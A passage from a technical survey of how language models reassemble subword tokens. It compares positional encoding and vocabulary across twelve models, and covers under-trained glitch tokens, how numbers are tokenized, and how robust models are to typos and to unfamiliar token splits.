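*Information Flow Routes* also reports that the smallest OPT and GPT-2 models process two reasoning tasks in similar ways. These models have the same vocabulary and the same number of layers and heads, so the result does not show which of these, if any, causes the similarity.

*TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, applies the same principle to statistics. One of its panels contains 39 tokenizers from 31 families. *TokEval* averages the scores within each family before calculating a correlation, so each family becomes a single data point. It also shuffles whole families when estimating how often a correlation would arise by chance. By this standard, finding a mechanism in ten models with GPT-2's vocabulary and one with LLaMA's would count as two data points rather than eleven.

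The table applies this rule to some of the findings so far:

| Finding in both models | Level | Vocabulary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token neurons in GPT-2 and OPT | Same kind of component | Same | Different |
| Attention followed by the MLP in GPT-J and GPT-Neo | Same procedure | Same | Same |
| Merging heads in Llama 2 and the translation models | Same kind of component | Different | Different |
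| Matched neurons in Pythia and OPT | Same neuron | Different | Overlapping |
| Whole-word vectors in Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Same outcome | Different | Unpublished mixtures |

The merging heads, matched neurons and whole-word vectors each count as two observations when testing the vocabulary's role. The merging heads are the most relevant to word assembly, because the matched neurons may not help join fragments, and different components could produce the whole-word vectors. But Llama 2 and the translation models are all transformers with BPE vocabularies, so finding merging heads in them doesn't show whether a model that divides text differently would develop them too.

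## The argument from shared vocabulary, tested on twelve models

Copied vocabularies are one possible explanation for the similar word-joining steps in so many models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most observations of word assembly come from models that use one of a few vocabularies.
2. A mechanism that works on tokens depends on which strings are tokens.
3. Finding the mechanism in several models of one tokenizer lineage is therefore only weak evidence that language models in general develop it.

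Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that the vocabulary causes the mechanism, because the same models might have developed the mechanism with other vocabularies.

### How many vocabularies there are

Busigin and Pinter compared twelve models from eight families, but these models use only five vocabularies. Six use GPT-2's, three use GPT-NeoX's, and Llama 2, Gemma 2 and BLOOM each use a different one.

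Kaplan and colleagues recovered whole words from Llama 3 and Yi-6B, which brings the total to at least seven models, though without evidence of how these two assemble the words.

Different vocabularies also have many tokens in common. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how language models and people organise meaning, reports that the overlap between tokenizer families often exceeds 60%. The researchers raised this figure by removing the symbol for a leading space before counting, which made "house" and " house" the same token. But the overlap probably includes many of the fragments that matter here. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* prints a sample of strings that occur in the vocabularies of Llama 2, Mistral, Llama 3, OLMo and GPT-4o, including "ound", "ator" and "oving". Researchers get similar pieces when they split ordinary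 English words by hand. Testing the mechanism on five vocabularies therefore provides more evidence than testing it on one, but the five tests are not entirely independent.

### What depends on the tokens

A vocabulary affects what a word-joining component learns. A head in GPT-2's first layer links "tarian" to "Liber", and it could not have learned this link if the tokenizer never produced "tarian". But the division of labour between attention and the MLP does not depend on any particular string, so a network could use the same procedure with a completely different list of tokens.

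*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how quickly models' outputs changed as more words were dropped from the input or more of its characters were corrupted. After eight text encoders, which turn passages into vectors, received the same additional training, the spread between their rates fell from 14.3% of the average rate to 2.8% for missing words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for corrupted characters. The study attributes the remaining spread to the tokenizers, since the same typo produces different tokens in different models. Language models that generate text showed a similar contrast. These measurements don't show which components differ, but they suggest that a tokenizer's influence is strongest below the level of the word.

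Models also differ in how they combine fragments, but these differences don't simply follow the vocabulary. Peng and colleagues tested six models on the same 3,432 English words and found three pairs with similar results: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, and Falcon and Qwen2.5. Only the two Llama models have the same vocabulary. The same pairs appeared in versions without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so the differences must arise before that stage. Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 both have unusually large vocabularies, so vocabulary size may matter more than the particular tokens.

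So the argument is right about models within one lineage. But the six models with GPT-2's vocabulary are still useful, because if they assemble words differently, something other than the vocabulary must cause the difference.

### Both stages in every model

For each model, Busigin and Pinter started from 338,850 candidate English words and kept those that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. This left 7,521 words for GPT-2's vocabulary, 8,651 for GPT-NeoX's and 28,006 for Gemma 2's. They then built pairs of split words, such as "po|or" and "err|or", and copied activations between the runs on the two words, as they had done in Llama 2.

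To find the layers where attention reads the first token, they copied the residual stream at "po" into the run on "err|or". The copy can help only before the last token has finished reading from the first. In all twelve models, it closed most of the gap in the lowest layers and progressively less in later ones. To locate the MLP's contribution, they copied MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones and measured the damage. In every model, the damage peaked in or just after the layers where attention read the first token.

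Part of this result follows from the design of a transformer. Only attention can carry "po" to "or", and replacing "err" with "po" early in the run is almost certain to produce most of "poor". The timing is more informative, because a model could have left "po" at its own position until a late layer or spread the MLP's work evenly over the whole network, and none of the twelve did. The models have been shown to match only in procedure, since Busigin and Pinter identified the individual heads only in Llama 2.

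They also measured how many layers the process takes, again by finding the first layer at which copying the last token's residual stream closed 80% of the gap. The table gives the result for two-token words in one model from each family, with layers numbered from zero:

| Model | Layers in total | Vocabulary | Training corpus | Positional encoding | 80% of gap closed at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
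| GPT-J 6B | 28 | GPT-2's | The Pile | Rotary | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | LLaMA's | Mixed web text | Rotary | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | Gemma's | Mixed web text | Rotary | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | GPT-NeoX's | The Pile | Rotary | 3 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | BLOOM's | ROOTS (multilingual) | Distance penalty | 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | GPT-2's | The Pile | Learned | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | GPT-2's | WebText | Learned | 7 |
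| OPT 6.7B | 32 | GPT-2's | Mixed web text | Learned | 10 |

The other four models fit the same pattern. The two smaller Pythia models reach 80% at layer 3, and GPT-2 Large and OPT 1.3B reach it at layer 7.

The 80% mark shows when the last token has collected most of the information it needs. Later MLPs may still have to finish assembling the word, so the mark mainly measures how quickly attention moves that information to the last token.

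### Depth follows positional encoding

All six models with rotary encoding reach 80% by layer 3, while the five with learned position vectors reach it at layers 5 to 10. Immediately after layer 1, the copy closes 52% to 83% of the gap in the rotary models but only 2% to 26% in the others. For four-token words, the rotary models reach 80% at layer 5 or 6 and the learned-position models at layers 11 to 17.

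GPT-J and OPT 6.7B both use GPT-2's vocabulary but are at opposite ends of the range, at layer 1 and layer 10, so the vocabulary does not determine the depth. Parameter count does not explain the pattern either, since Pythia reaches 80% at layer 3 whether it has 410 million, 1 billion or 6.9 billion parameters.

With so few families, chance could still play a part. If we count each family once and leave out BLOOM, four families use rotary positions and three use learned positions. There are 35 ways to choose three families out of seven, so if positional encoding were irrelevant, the three learned-position families would be the slowest three one time in 35. That is unlikely, but Busigin and Pinter also checked the depth against width, parameter count, tokenizer, corpus and other properties, and each additional check makes it more likely that some property will fit by accident.

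The clean division also depends on counting layers rather than measuring their share of the network. Pythia 1B uses four of its 16 layers, or 25%, while GPT-2 XL uses eight of 48, or 17%. The number of layers is probably the better measure, because attention can move information once in each layer, however many layers follow.

Busigin and Pinter label Gemma 2's tokenizer "SP Unigram", which looks wrong. SP stands for SentencePiece, a software library. Unigram is an alternative to BPE that starts with a large set of candidate strings and removes the least useful ones, so it has no merge list. Hayase and colleagues report that Google trained Gemma's tokenizer with SentencePiece's version of BPE, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) found merge rules in the tokenizer of the later Gemma 3. If Gemma 2 also uses BPE, then all twelve models do, and the comparison provides no evidence about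 other algorithms.

The number of single-token words for BLOOM is also doubtful. Busigin and Pinter list 8,933, the same as for Llama 2, although BLOOM's vocabulary is almost eight times as large. This may be a copying error. The two models have different numbers of word pairs, so such an error need not affect BLOOM's layer results, but the reported size of its word pool is unreliable.

### GPT-J beside GPT-Neo and Pythia

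Two comparisons hold several properties constant, and GPT-J is part of both:

| | GPT-J 6B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | GPT-2's | GPT-NeoX's | GPT-2's |
| Training corpus | The Pile | The Pile | The Pile |
| Positional encoding | Rotary | Rotary | Learned |
| Attention and MLP | In parallel | In parallel | One after the other |
| 80% layer, two-token words | 1 | 3 | 5 |
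| 80% layer, three-token words | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 80% layer, four-token words | 5 | 6 | 11 |

GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a vocabulary and a training corpus, and Busigin and Pinter drew the test words for both from the same pool. But GPT-Neo needs four more layers than GPT-J to assemble two-token words and six more for longer ones, so neither the vocabulary nor the corpus can explain the difference.

GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B have different vocabularies but share a corpus, positional encoding, layer design and width. Immediately after layer 1, the copy closes 62.2% of the gap in Pythia, much closer to GPT-J's 82.8% than to GPT-Neo's 4.0%. So a model with a different vocabulary can still assemble words early.

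The 80% layers are less clear. Pythia is exactly halfway between GPT-J and GPT-Neo for two- and three-token words, and is much closer to GPT-J only for four-token words. The vocabulary could therefore still make a difference of two or three layers. Pythia also has four more layers than GPT-J and was tested on a different set of words, and either might explain the gap.

### Why positional encoding could matter

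Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with rotary encoding can find the preceding token precisely in a single layer. With learned position vectors, the model has to do extra work to recover the distance, which could spread the transfer over several layers. They say this explanation fits all twelve models but that they have not tested it.

The formula for rotary encoding shows how a head could do this. The model divides queries and keys into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle θ for every position in the text. For a single pair, the attention score between positions i and j is proportional to

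cos(θ(i − j) − φ),

where φ is an angle that the head can learn through its weights. Suppose that θ and φ are both 1 radian. The cosine is then 0.54 for the current token, 1 for the previous token, 0.54 for the one before that and −0.42 for the next one back. The head therefore prefers the previous token wherever the word occurs in the text. The pattern nearly repeats after six tokens, so the head has to combine several pairs that rotate at different speeds. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B rotate only a quarter of the entries, according to Black and colleagues, which leaves the rest free to compare the tokens themselves at any distance.

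*CRoPE* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It argues that a single attention layer with rotary encoding can solve a simple task in which the current token determines how far away a head should attend. With absolute positions, the model adds the token and position vectors before the first layer, which fixes their relative weight. According to the paper, this makes the task impossible for a single attention layer.

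But joining fragments is easier, because the two tokens of a two-token word are always one position apart. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of the smallest GPT-2 suggests that first-layer heads can find the right fragment at least some of the time, even with learned positions. The heads' preference for nearby tokens may be too broad to deliver a strong signal in one step. That would fit the result for GPT-2 XL, where copying the residual stream after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. As far as these studies show, nobody has made both measurements on the same GPT-2 model.

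The short test inputs may also exaggerate the difference. Kamoda and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 give very high attention scores to the first position in a text, but nearby tokens outweigh it as the text grows longer. The start marker in Busigin and Pinter's inputs may therefore draw attention away from the first fragment. Their probes for successful assembly, which they also trained on words inside Wikipedia sentences, do show a more gradual rise in learned-position models, but a probe shows when the outcome becomes predictable, not when attention delivers the information. Repeating the copying experiment on words several hundred tokens into a text would be a better check.

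BLOOM only partly fits the explanation. Its distance penalty gives attention direct access to relative position, but the penalty is always smallest for the current token, so no head can prefer the previous token by position alone. This may be why BLOOM takes more layers than the rotary models. It takes until layer 5 for two-token words, layer 10 for three and layer 17 for four, which is as late as GPT-2 XL. Busigin and Pinter take BLOOM as a sign that access to relative position matters in general, but the result for four-token words hardly supports this. BLOOM also has a different vocabulary and a multilingual corpus.

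### The missing combination

All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's vocabulary, and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. Leaving out BLOOM, the models fill three of four possible combinations. The numbers in brackets are the 80% layers for two-token words:

| | GPT-2's vocabulary | Another vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned positions** | GPT-Neo 1.3B (5), GPT-2 Large (7), GPT-2 XL (7), OPT 1.3B (7), OPT 6.7B (10) | **Empty** |
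| **Rotary encoding** | GPT-J 6B (1) | Llama 2 7B (2), Gemma 2 2B (2), Pythia 410M (3), 1B (3) and 6.9B (3) |

Only GPT-J's result distinguishes an explanation based on vocabulary from one based on positional encoding. Among the other models, those with GPT-2's vocabulary are all slow and those with another vocabulary are all fast, so vocabulary explains their results just as well as positional encoding does.

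GPT-J also differs from GPT-Neo in size, with more than four times as many parameters and twice the width. OPT 6.7B helps rule out size as the reason, because it has the same vocabulary and width as GPT-J and slightly more parameters, yet it needs until layer 10. OPT was trained on a different corpus, but *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) lists the Pile as one of OPT's sources.

The two models also arrange their layers differently. GPT-Neo runs the MLP after attention, while GPT-J runs both on the same input and adds the results:

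x′ = x + attention(x) + MLP(x).

GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so an MLP cannot use what attention adds until the next layer. If this has any effect, it should delay composition. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 run attention and the MLP one after the other and also compose quickly, so the parallel design is unlikely to explain GPT-J's speed.

These checks make positional encoding a more plausible explanation than vocabulary alone. But learned positions might delay word assembly only when combined with GPT-2's vocabulary, and no model in the comparison can rule this out. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a comparison of nineteen models with seven groups of tokenizers. Model family predicted agreement between models better than the tokenizer did, but the sample was too small to show that the tokenizer had no effect.

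### Models that could fill the gap

The comparison lacks a model that has learned positions and a vocabulary other than GPT-2's. Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released in 2022, has both. According to *Galactica* (2022), its developers built its vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with BPE from 2% of the training data. Its 1.3-billion- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions have the same number of layers and the same width as the two OPT models in the comparison. Galactica should reach 80% at around layers 5 to 10 if positional encoding determines the depth, or at about layer 2 or 3 if GPT-2's vocabulary is what makes the other models reach it later.

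A slow result in Galactica would be harder to interpret than a fast one, because it might come from the model's lack of bias terms, the learned constants that many models add to their calculations. In the smallest GPT-2, a bias term in the query helps attention heads attend more to recent tokens. Galactica also differs in its scientific training corpus.

OpenAI's original GPT is a second candidate. *Adapting GPT, GPT-2 and BERT Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2021) describes it as a 12-layer model with learned position embeddings and 40,000 BPE units. It is much smaller than any of the twelve models and was trained only on books, so Galactica would make a better comparison.

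The Cerebras-GPT models could make the comparison with GPT-J more convincing, though they would not fill the empty cell. They have GPT-2's vocabulary and learned positions and range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, according to *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Like GPT-J, they were trained on the Pile. A version of about GPT-J's size would remove most of the size difference that complicates the comparison with GPT-Neo.

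Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen rotary models of about one billion parameters to study performance and robustness to altered text. The models differ only in their tokenizers, which include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and BLOOM, so measuring the 80% layer in each would show directly whether the vocabulary changes the depth of word assembly. Every model processed about 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text also varied, from about 100 gigabytes for a tokenizer that uses single bytes to 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's.

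These models would be less suitable for testing whether individual neurons or heads recur, because Altıntaş and colleagues gave all fourteen the same initial weights, including the same starting vector for any token that appears in several vocabularies. Matching components might therefore result from the shared initial weights.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) describes two more groups of rotary models, called VISTA. The models in each group share a design but have different tokenizers. The larger design has 24 layers and about 350 million parameters. Training it once with each combination of positions (learned or rotary) and vocabulary (GPT-2's or another) would fill all four cells under the same conditions. Even the slowest of the twelve models reached 80% at layer 10 for two-token words, so 24 layers should be enough to measure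 the difference.

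## What does follow the vocabulary: dead tokens, numbers and misspellings

In the twelve-model comparison, positional encoding explained the depth of word assembly better than the vocabulary did. But a model does inherit some things from a copied vocabulary. The clearest example is a token that the tokenizer can produce but that almost never appeared in the model's training data.

### Tokens that training missed

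A token is under-trained if its string hardly occurs in the model's training text, which leaves its embedding close to arbitrary. If such a token makes the model behave strangely, researchers call it a glitch token. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", in GPT-2's vocabulary.

The same vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", a username. BPE keeps the shorter tokens it merges into longer ones, so " TheNitrome" has an entry too, although it hardly ever occurs by itself. One document can create such entries. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single file that repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model.

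Land and Bartolo searched more than 20 open models for under-trained tokens, mainly by examining their embeddings. Most of these models have separate tables for input and output embeddings. In these, the training text changes a token's input vector only when the token occurs, while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step, pulls the vector towards zero. A very short input vector therefore suggests that a token is under-trained.

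GPT-2 uses one table for both purposes, so every training step changes every row, because the network has to lower the scores of all the tokens that do not come next. Tokens that never come next drift in a similar direction. For such models, Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of entries known to be unused into a reference vector u and compared each token's vector e with it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) ÷ (|e| × |u|).

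They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. They also ran this test on OLMo's whole vocabulary, and over 90% of the confirmed tokens were in the most suspicious 2%.

### The same list with different gaps

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
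|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The two later models inherited the token from GPT-2's vocabulary but did not learn a usable embedding for it from their own training text.

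Under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between a model's vocabulary and its training text. EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, but only GPT-NeoX's vocabulary came from that text, and GPT-J has 20 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's vocabulary with a different training corpus, and it has 178 of these tokens, compared with GPT-NeoX's 10.

Some of the gap between OLMo and GPT-NeoX-20B may have another cause. GPT-NeoX's training code applied weight decay only to the embeddings in use at each step, so tokens that rarely appeared in training were probably less damaged. GPT-2's counts are also not strictly comparable with GPT-J's, because the search used a different indicator for models with a single embedding table for input and output.

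Tokens from GPT-4's vocabulary have spread in the same way. " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in Llama 3 8B, StableLM2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, all of which copied or extended that vocabulary. Land and Bartolo could not inspect the weights of OpenAI's closed models, so they used the shared entries to predict which strings those models would mishandle. Every OpenAI model they tested that was older than GPT-4o, which has a different vocabulary, failed to handle many of these strings correctly.

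*MUTANT* (2025) later compared two tokenizers that were trained on the same corpus and share the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one kept adding word fragments, while the other switched to multi-word sequences. A one-billion-parameter model with the first tokenizer had far more under-trained tokens than one with the second, so late, rare merges are a major source of such tokens.

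Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, found that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space, and that different tokenizers and models have different ones. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that glitch tokens also disturb attention. In an early Qwen model, attention values were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and mostly between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

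### Feeding the network the pieces instead

If a token has a bad embedding, the network may still be able to handle the same string when it is split into other tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They replaced each glitch token with well-trained tokens that spell the same string, without changing the network. This repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average.

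Their definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. A token qualifies if the model cannot repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so a well-trained word can count as a glitch token if the model miscounts its letters. By this definition, 17.2% of the vocabulary fails in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 12.4% in the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same tokenizer. The repair does not depend on the broad definition, because it still worked for 82.2% of the tokens that the model could not repeat.

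Whether splitting a token repairs it depends on where the split falls. In three of the models, undoing the token's last merge repaired 38% to 44% of tokens, while the best of several tested splits repaired 85% to 89%. Llama 2 was also sensitive to the position of the cut, assembling "ad|vanced" but not "advance|d".

A model can repeat or spell a string piece by piece without representing it as a whole, so these tests are weak evidence of detokenization. Questions about what the strings refer to are more informative. Tang and colleagues found that the repair raised accuracy on such questions from 43.7% to 69.3%, averaged over five models. This suggests that the networks had learned something about many of these strings and could retrieve it from the fragments but not from the single token.

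### How a number is cut

Altıntaş and colleagues describe three main ways that tokenizers split numbers. Some give every digit its own token. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Others have no special rule for numbers, so the split depends on the merges, which may keep a common year as one token and split the following year into two.

The convention changes what a network has to do in order to add. Take 1337 + 285 = 1622:

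| Convention | First number | Second number | Answer | Possible number tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, 3, 3, 7 | 2, 8, 5 | 1, 6, 2, 2 | 10 |
| Groups of three | 133, 7 | 285 | 162, 2 | 1,110 |
| Merges only (one possibility) | 13, 37 | 285 | 16, 22 | Depends on the vocabulary |

With single-digit tokens, a component can add the 7 and the 5 directly, then the 3 and the 8, and so on. It has only 100 pairs of digits to learn, plus the carrying. With three-digit tokens, "133" covers the thousands, hundreds and tens, while "285" covers the hundreds, tens and units. To write "162", the network has to separate the "28" in "285" from the "5", add 28 to 133, and add the 1 carried from 7 + 5. It can hardly memorise the sums instead, because there are a million pairs of three-digit tokens.

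When a tokenizer merges digits irregularly, two numbers of the same length can be split differently, so their tokens cover different digit places. A component that matches tokens by their order would then work for some sums and fail for others.

A left-to-right network also has the "Trend" problem in all three conventions. The first token of a number may stand for thousands or millions, depending on how many digits follow, and the network processes that token before it receives those digits. The tokenization alone creates these requirements, and different networks could meet them in different ways.

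Stability AI used GPT-4's vocabulary for StableLM2 but added a rule that splits numbers into digits. Land and Bartolo found that the inherited multi-digit tokens were untrained, since the tokenizer no longer produced them. "133" is therefore a dead token in StableLM2, though it is an ordinary one in Llama 3, which kept the three-digit groups. The added rule probably also explains some of the differences between how StableLM2 and GPT-4 split longer texts.

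### Missing words and wrong letters

A misspelling can change a word's tokens completely. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* measured the effect on nine embedding models, which are encoders trained to compare the meanings of sentences. It randomly removed words or replaced characters, then checked how well the models' similarity scores still matched human judgements.

The nine models got worse at almost the same rate when words were missing, but their results varied more when characters were corrupted. With one word in ten missing, they kept between 87% and 89% of their original score. With one character in ten replaced, they kept between 51% and 63%. The standard deviation across models, divided by their mean at each noise level and then averaged over the levels, was 2.2% for missing words and 14.2% for corrupted characters.

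The study attributes the difference to tokenization and counted the affected tokens to support this explanation. Removing a word changes 1.0 to 1.7 tokens on average, while replacing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7, because the tokenizer splits the altered word again.

Two experiments support the same conclusion. In one, the researchers kept the share of corrupted characters constant but grouped them into longer runs, so that fewer words were damaged. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. In the other, they gave four models the same additional training. The character-level model kept 70% of its score when a tenth of the characters were wrong, while the three with subword vocabularies kept 49% to 55%. All four handled missing words about equally well.

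The evidence from models that share a tokenizer is less clear. Variation under character noise fell from 14.2% to 5.6% within a group of MiniLM models and to 8.6% within a BERT-based group. But models in each group also share a design, and the study lists MiniLM and one of the BERT-based families under the same type of tokenizer, so the two groups may not have different vocabularies.

The study's results for 18 language models that generate text are a stronger reason for caution. Variation was lower overall, at 2.0% for words and 4.8% for characters. Seven of the 18 are Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokenizer. With a tenth of the characters corrupted, the change in these seven models' predictions ranged from 0.266 to 0.363 on the study's scale, which covers about 80% of the range for all 18 (0.241 to 0.363). A vocabulary determines what fragments a typo produces, but models with the same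 vocabulary can still differ widely in how well they recover from it. Llama 2 recovered from some of the typos in Kaplan and colleagues' tests.

### Fourteen models that differ in the tokenizer

Comparisons of released models always involve other differences, most of which the fourteen models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained avoid. To test these models, the researchers wrote 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and had native speakers translate them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The speakers then altered the questions in realistic ways, for instance with typos, missing accents or the wrong keyboard. With sets on mathematics and science, the test has about 5,000 items. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

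drop = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on clean text.

The table gives this drop for half of the models. "Noise" includes typos, scanning errors and misplaced spaces, and "styled characters" are unusual Unicode versions of ordinary letters.

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Styled characters | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
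| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

XGLM does well on styled characters because its tokenizer first converts them to ordinary letters, so the network receives nearly the same tokens as it would for unstyled text.

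TokenMonster has the lowest average drop, although its 32,000 tokens come only from English text. It looks ahead before it chooses a split and limits the number of ways the same word can appear. For example, it treats "hello" the same with or without a leading space. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes the model robust.

However, the score favors models that are less accurate on clean text, and TokenMonster's model was one of these. With four answers to choose from, guessing gives 25% accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 25% loses 0.72 of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 25% loses only 0.50. TokenMonster's lower accuracy on clean text could therefore explain part of its lead.

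The other thirteen averages lie between 0.22 and 0.27, so models with very different vocabularies are similarly robust overall. Model size also makes little difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 at both 300 million and one billion parameters and 0.22 at 7 billion.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* tested the same models on many other tasks. Within a language, the best and worst models were 4.5 percentage points apart on average, and no measured tokenizer property reliably predicted the ranking. It also notes that the models still differ in total size, from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, because a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table.

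### Fifty-four tokenizers in 31 languages

In a later, larger experiment, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The main models have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on the same mixture of 31 languages. The researchers trained 52 of the tokenizers themselves, varying the algorithm, the pre-tokenization rules, the character encoding and the training text.

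The main measure is bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes, so lower is better. For all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer made more difference than changing the random seed. Languages with less training text were more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, and leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the result worse for every language. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one.

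Bits per byte is not a neutral measure, though. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, consider an untrained model that gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its score is

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

Suppose one tokenizer has 32,768 entries and needs 0.25 tokens per byte, and another has 131,072 entries and needs 0.21. The untrained models score 3.75 and 3.57 bits per byte, so the second appears better although neither has learned anything. The measure itself could therefore explain some of the differences between the 54 tokenizers. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because Meister and colleagues also tested grammar by accuracy and found that the tokenizer mattered more than the seed in 21 of 24 languages. That result is less certain, since the grammar test has few items in many of the languages.

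Schaeffer and Koyejo also analysed the probabilities that the fourteen models and a second group assigned to answers on standard multiple-choice tests. They separated the probability of giving any listed answer from the probability of then choosing the right one. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first, which does not affect accuracy.

All four studies measure model outputs, and none examines attention heads or neurons. A difference in robustness between two of the fourteen models could therefore come from different word-joining components or from the same components working on less familiar fragments.

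### Which strings, and what happens to them

A vocabulary determines which strings reach the network as one token, which arrive in pieces and which entries risk going untrained. It does not by itself determine how the network processes the pieces. GPT-J has the same token list as GPT-2, including the entry for " SolidGoldMagikarp", and any component it has for joining fragments must work with the fragments on that list. But it assembles words about as early as Llama 2 and Pythia do, and much earlier than GPT-2 XL, which also has GPT-2's list.

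With numbers, the vocabulary may change the procedure as well as the strings. A network that receives "133|7" and "285" has to take a token apart before it can add, while one that receives single digits does not. Subword vocabularies differ less in this respect for ordinary English words, because the network has to join the pieces whether it receives "low|er" or "l|ower".

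## The argument from the common problem: unfamiliar splits and models without subwords

If every network that receives words in pieces has to put them back together, many models could develop similar solutions without having a vocabulary in common. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fragment has the same embedding in every word that contains it, so the embedding cannot carry the word's meaning.
2. In a left-to-right model, the last-subword position is the first that can draw on all the fragments.
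3. A network predicts text better if it has one representation for each word.
4. Training therefore produces word assembly at the last-subword position, whatever the vocabulary.

### Where each step is open to doubt

The first premise clearly holds for "or", but it is weaker for "vanced", whose embedding could almost identify "advanced" by itself. How much the network must still do to identify the word therefore depends on the vocabulary, and it must do the most when the tokens are single letters or bytes.

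The second premise establishes the earliest position where the network can combine a word's fragments, but the network could also combine them at the next token or leave them at their own positions. The premise doesn't apply to models such as RoBERTa, which process text in both directions.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps explain the third premise. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits the plural into "diction|aries", so the two forms share no token. A network can apply what it has learned about "dictionary" to the plural only if it connects them in some other way, such as through a word-level representation. The benefit of doing so is small for rare words, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues never recovered some multi-token words from Llama 2.

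Even if all three premises are true, they only give a reason to expect the network to produce a word-level vector, which it could do in several ways. The transformer architecture may explain much of the two-stage procedure that Busigin and Pinter found in all twelve models.

### Splits that the network did not learn from

Llama 3.1's tokenizer has "table" as a single token, so it would never produce "t|ab|le". If the network had learned to join only the fragment sequences its tokenizer produces, it should fail on such input.

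Zheng and colleagues tested this on three models that had been through instruction tuning. They ran 20 benchmarks with the usual tokens and then with two kinds of non-canonical tokenization, without retraining the models. One was a random choice from all the splits finer than the canonical one, and the other used single characters. The table gives the average share of its original score that each model kept, in per cent:

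| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

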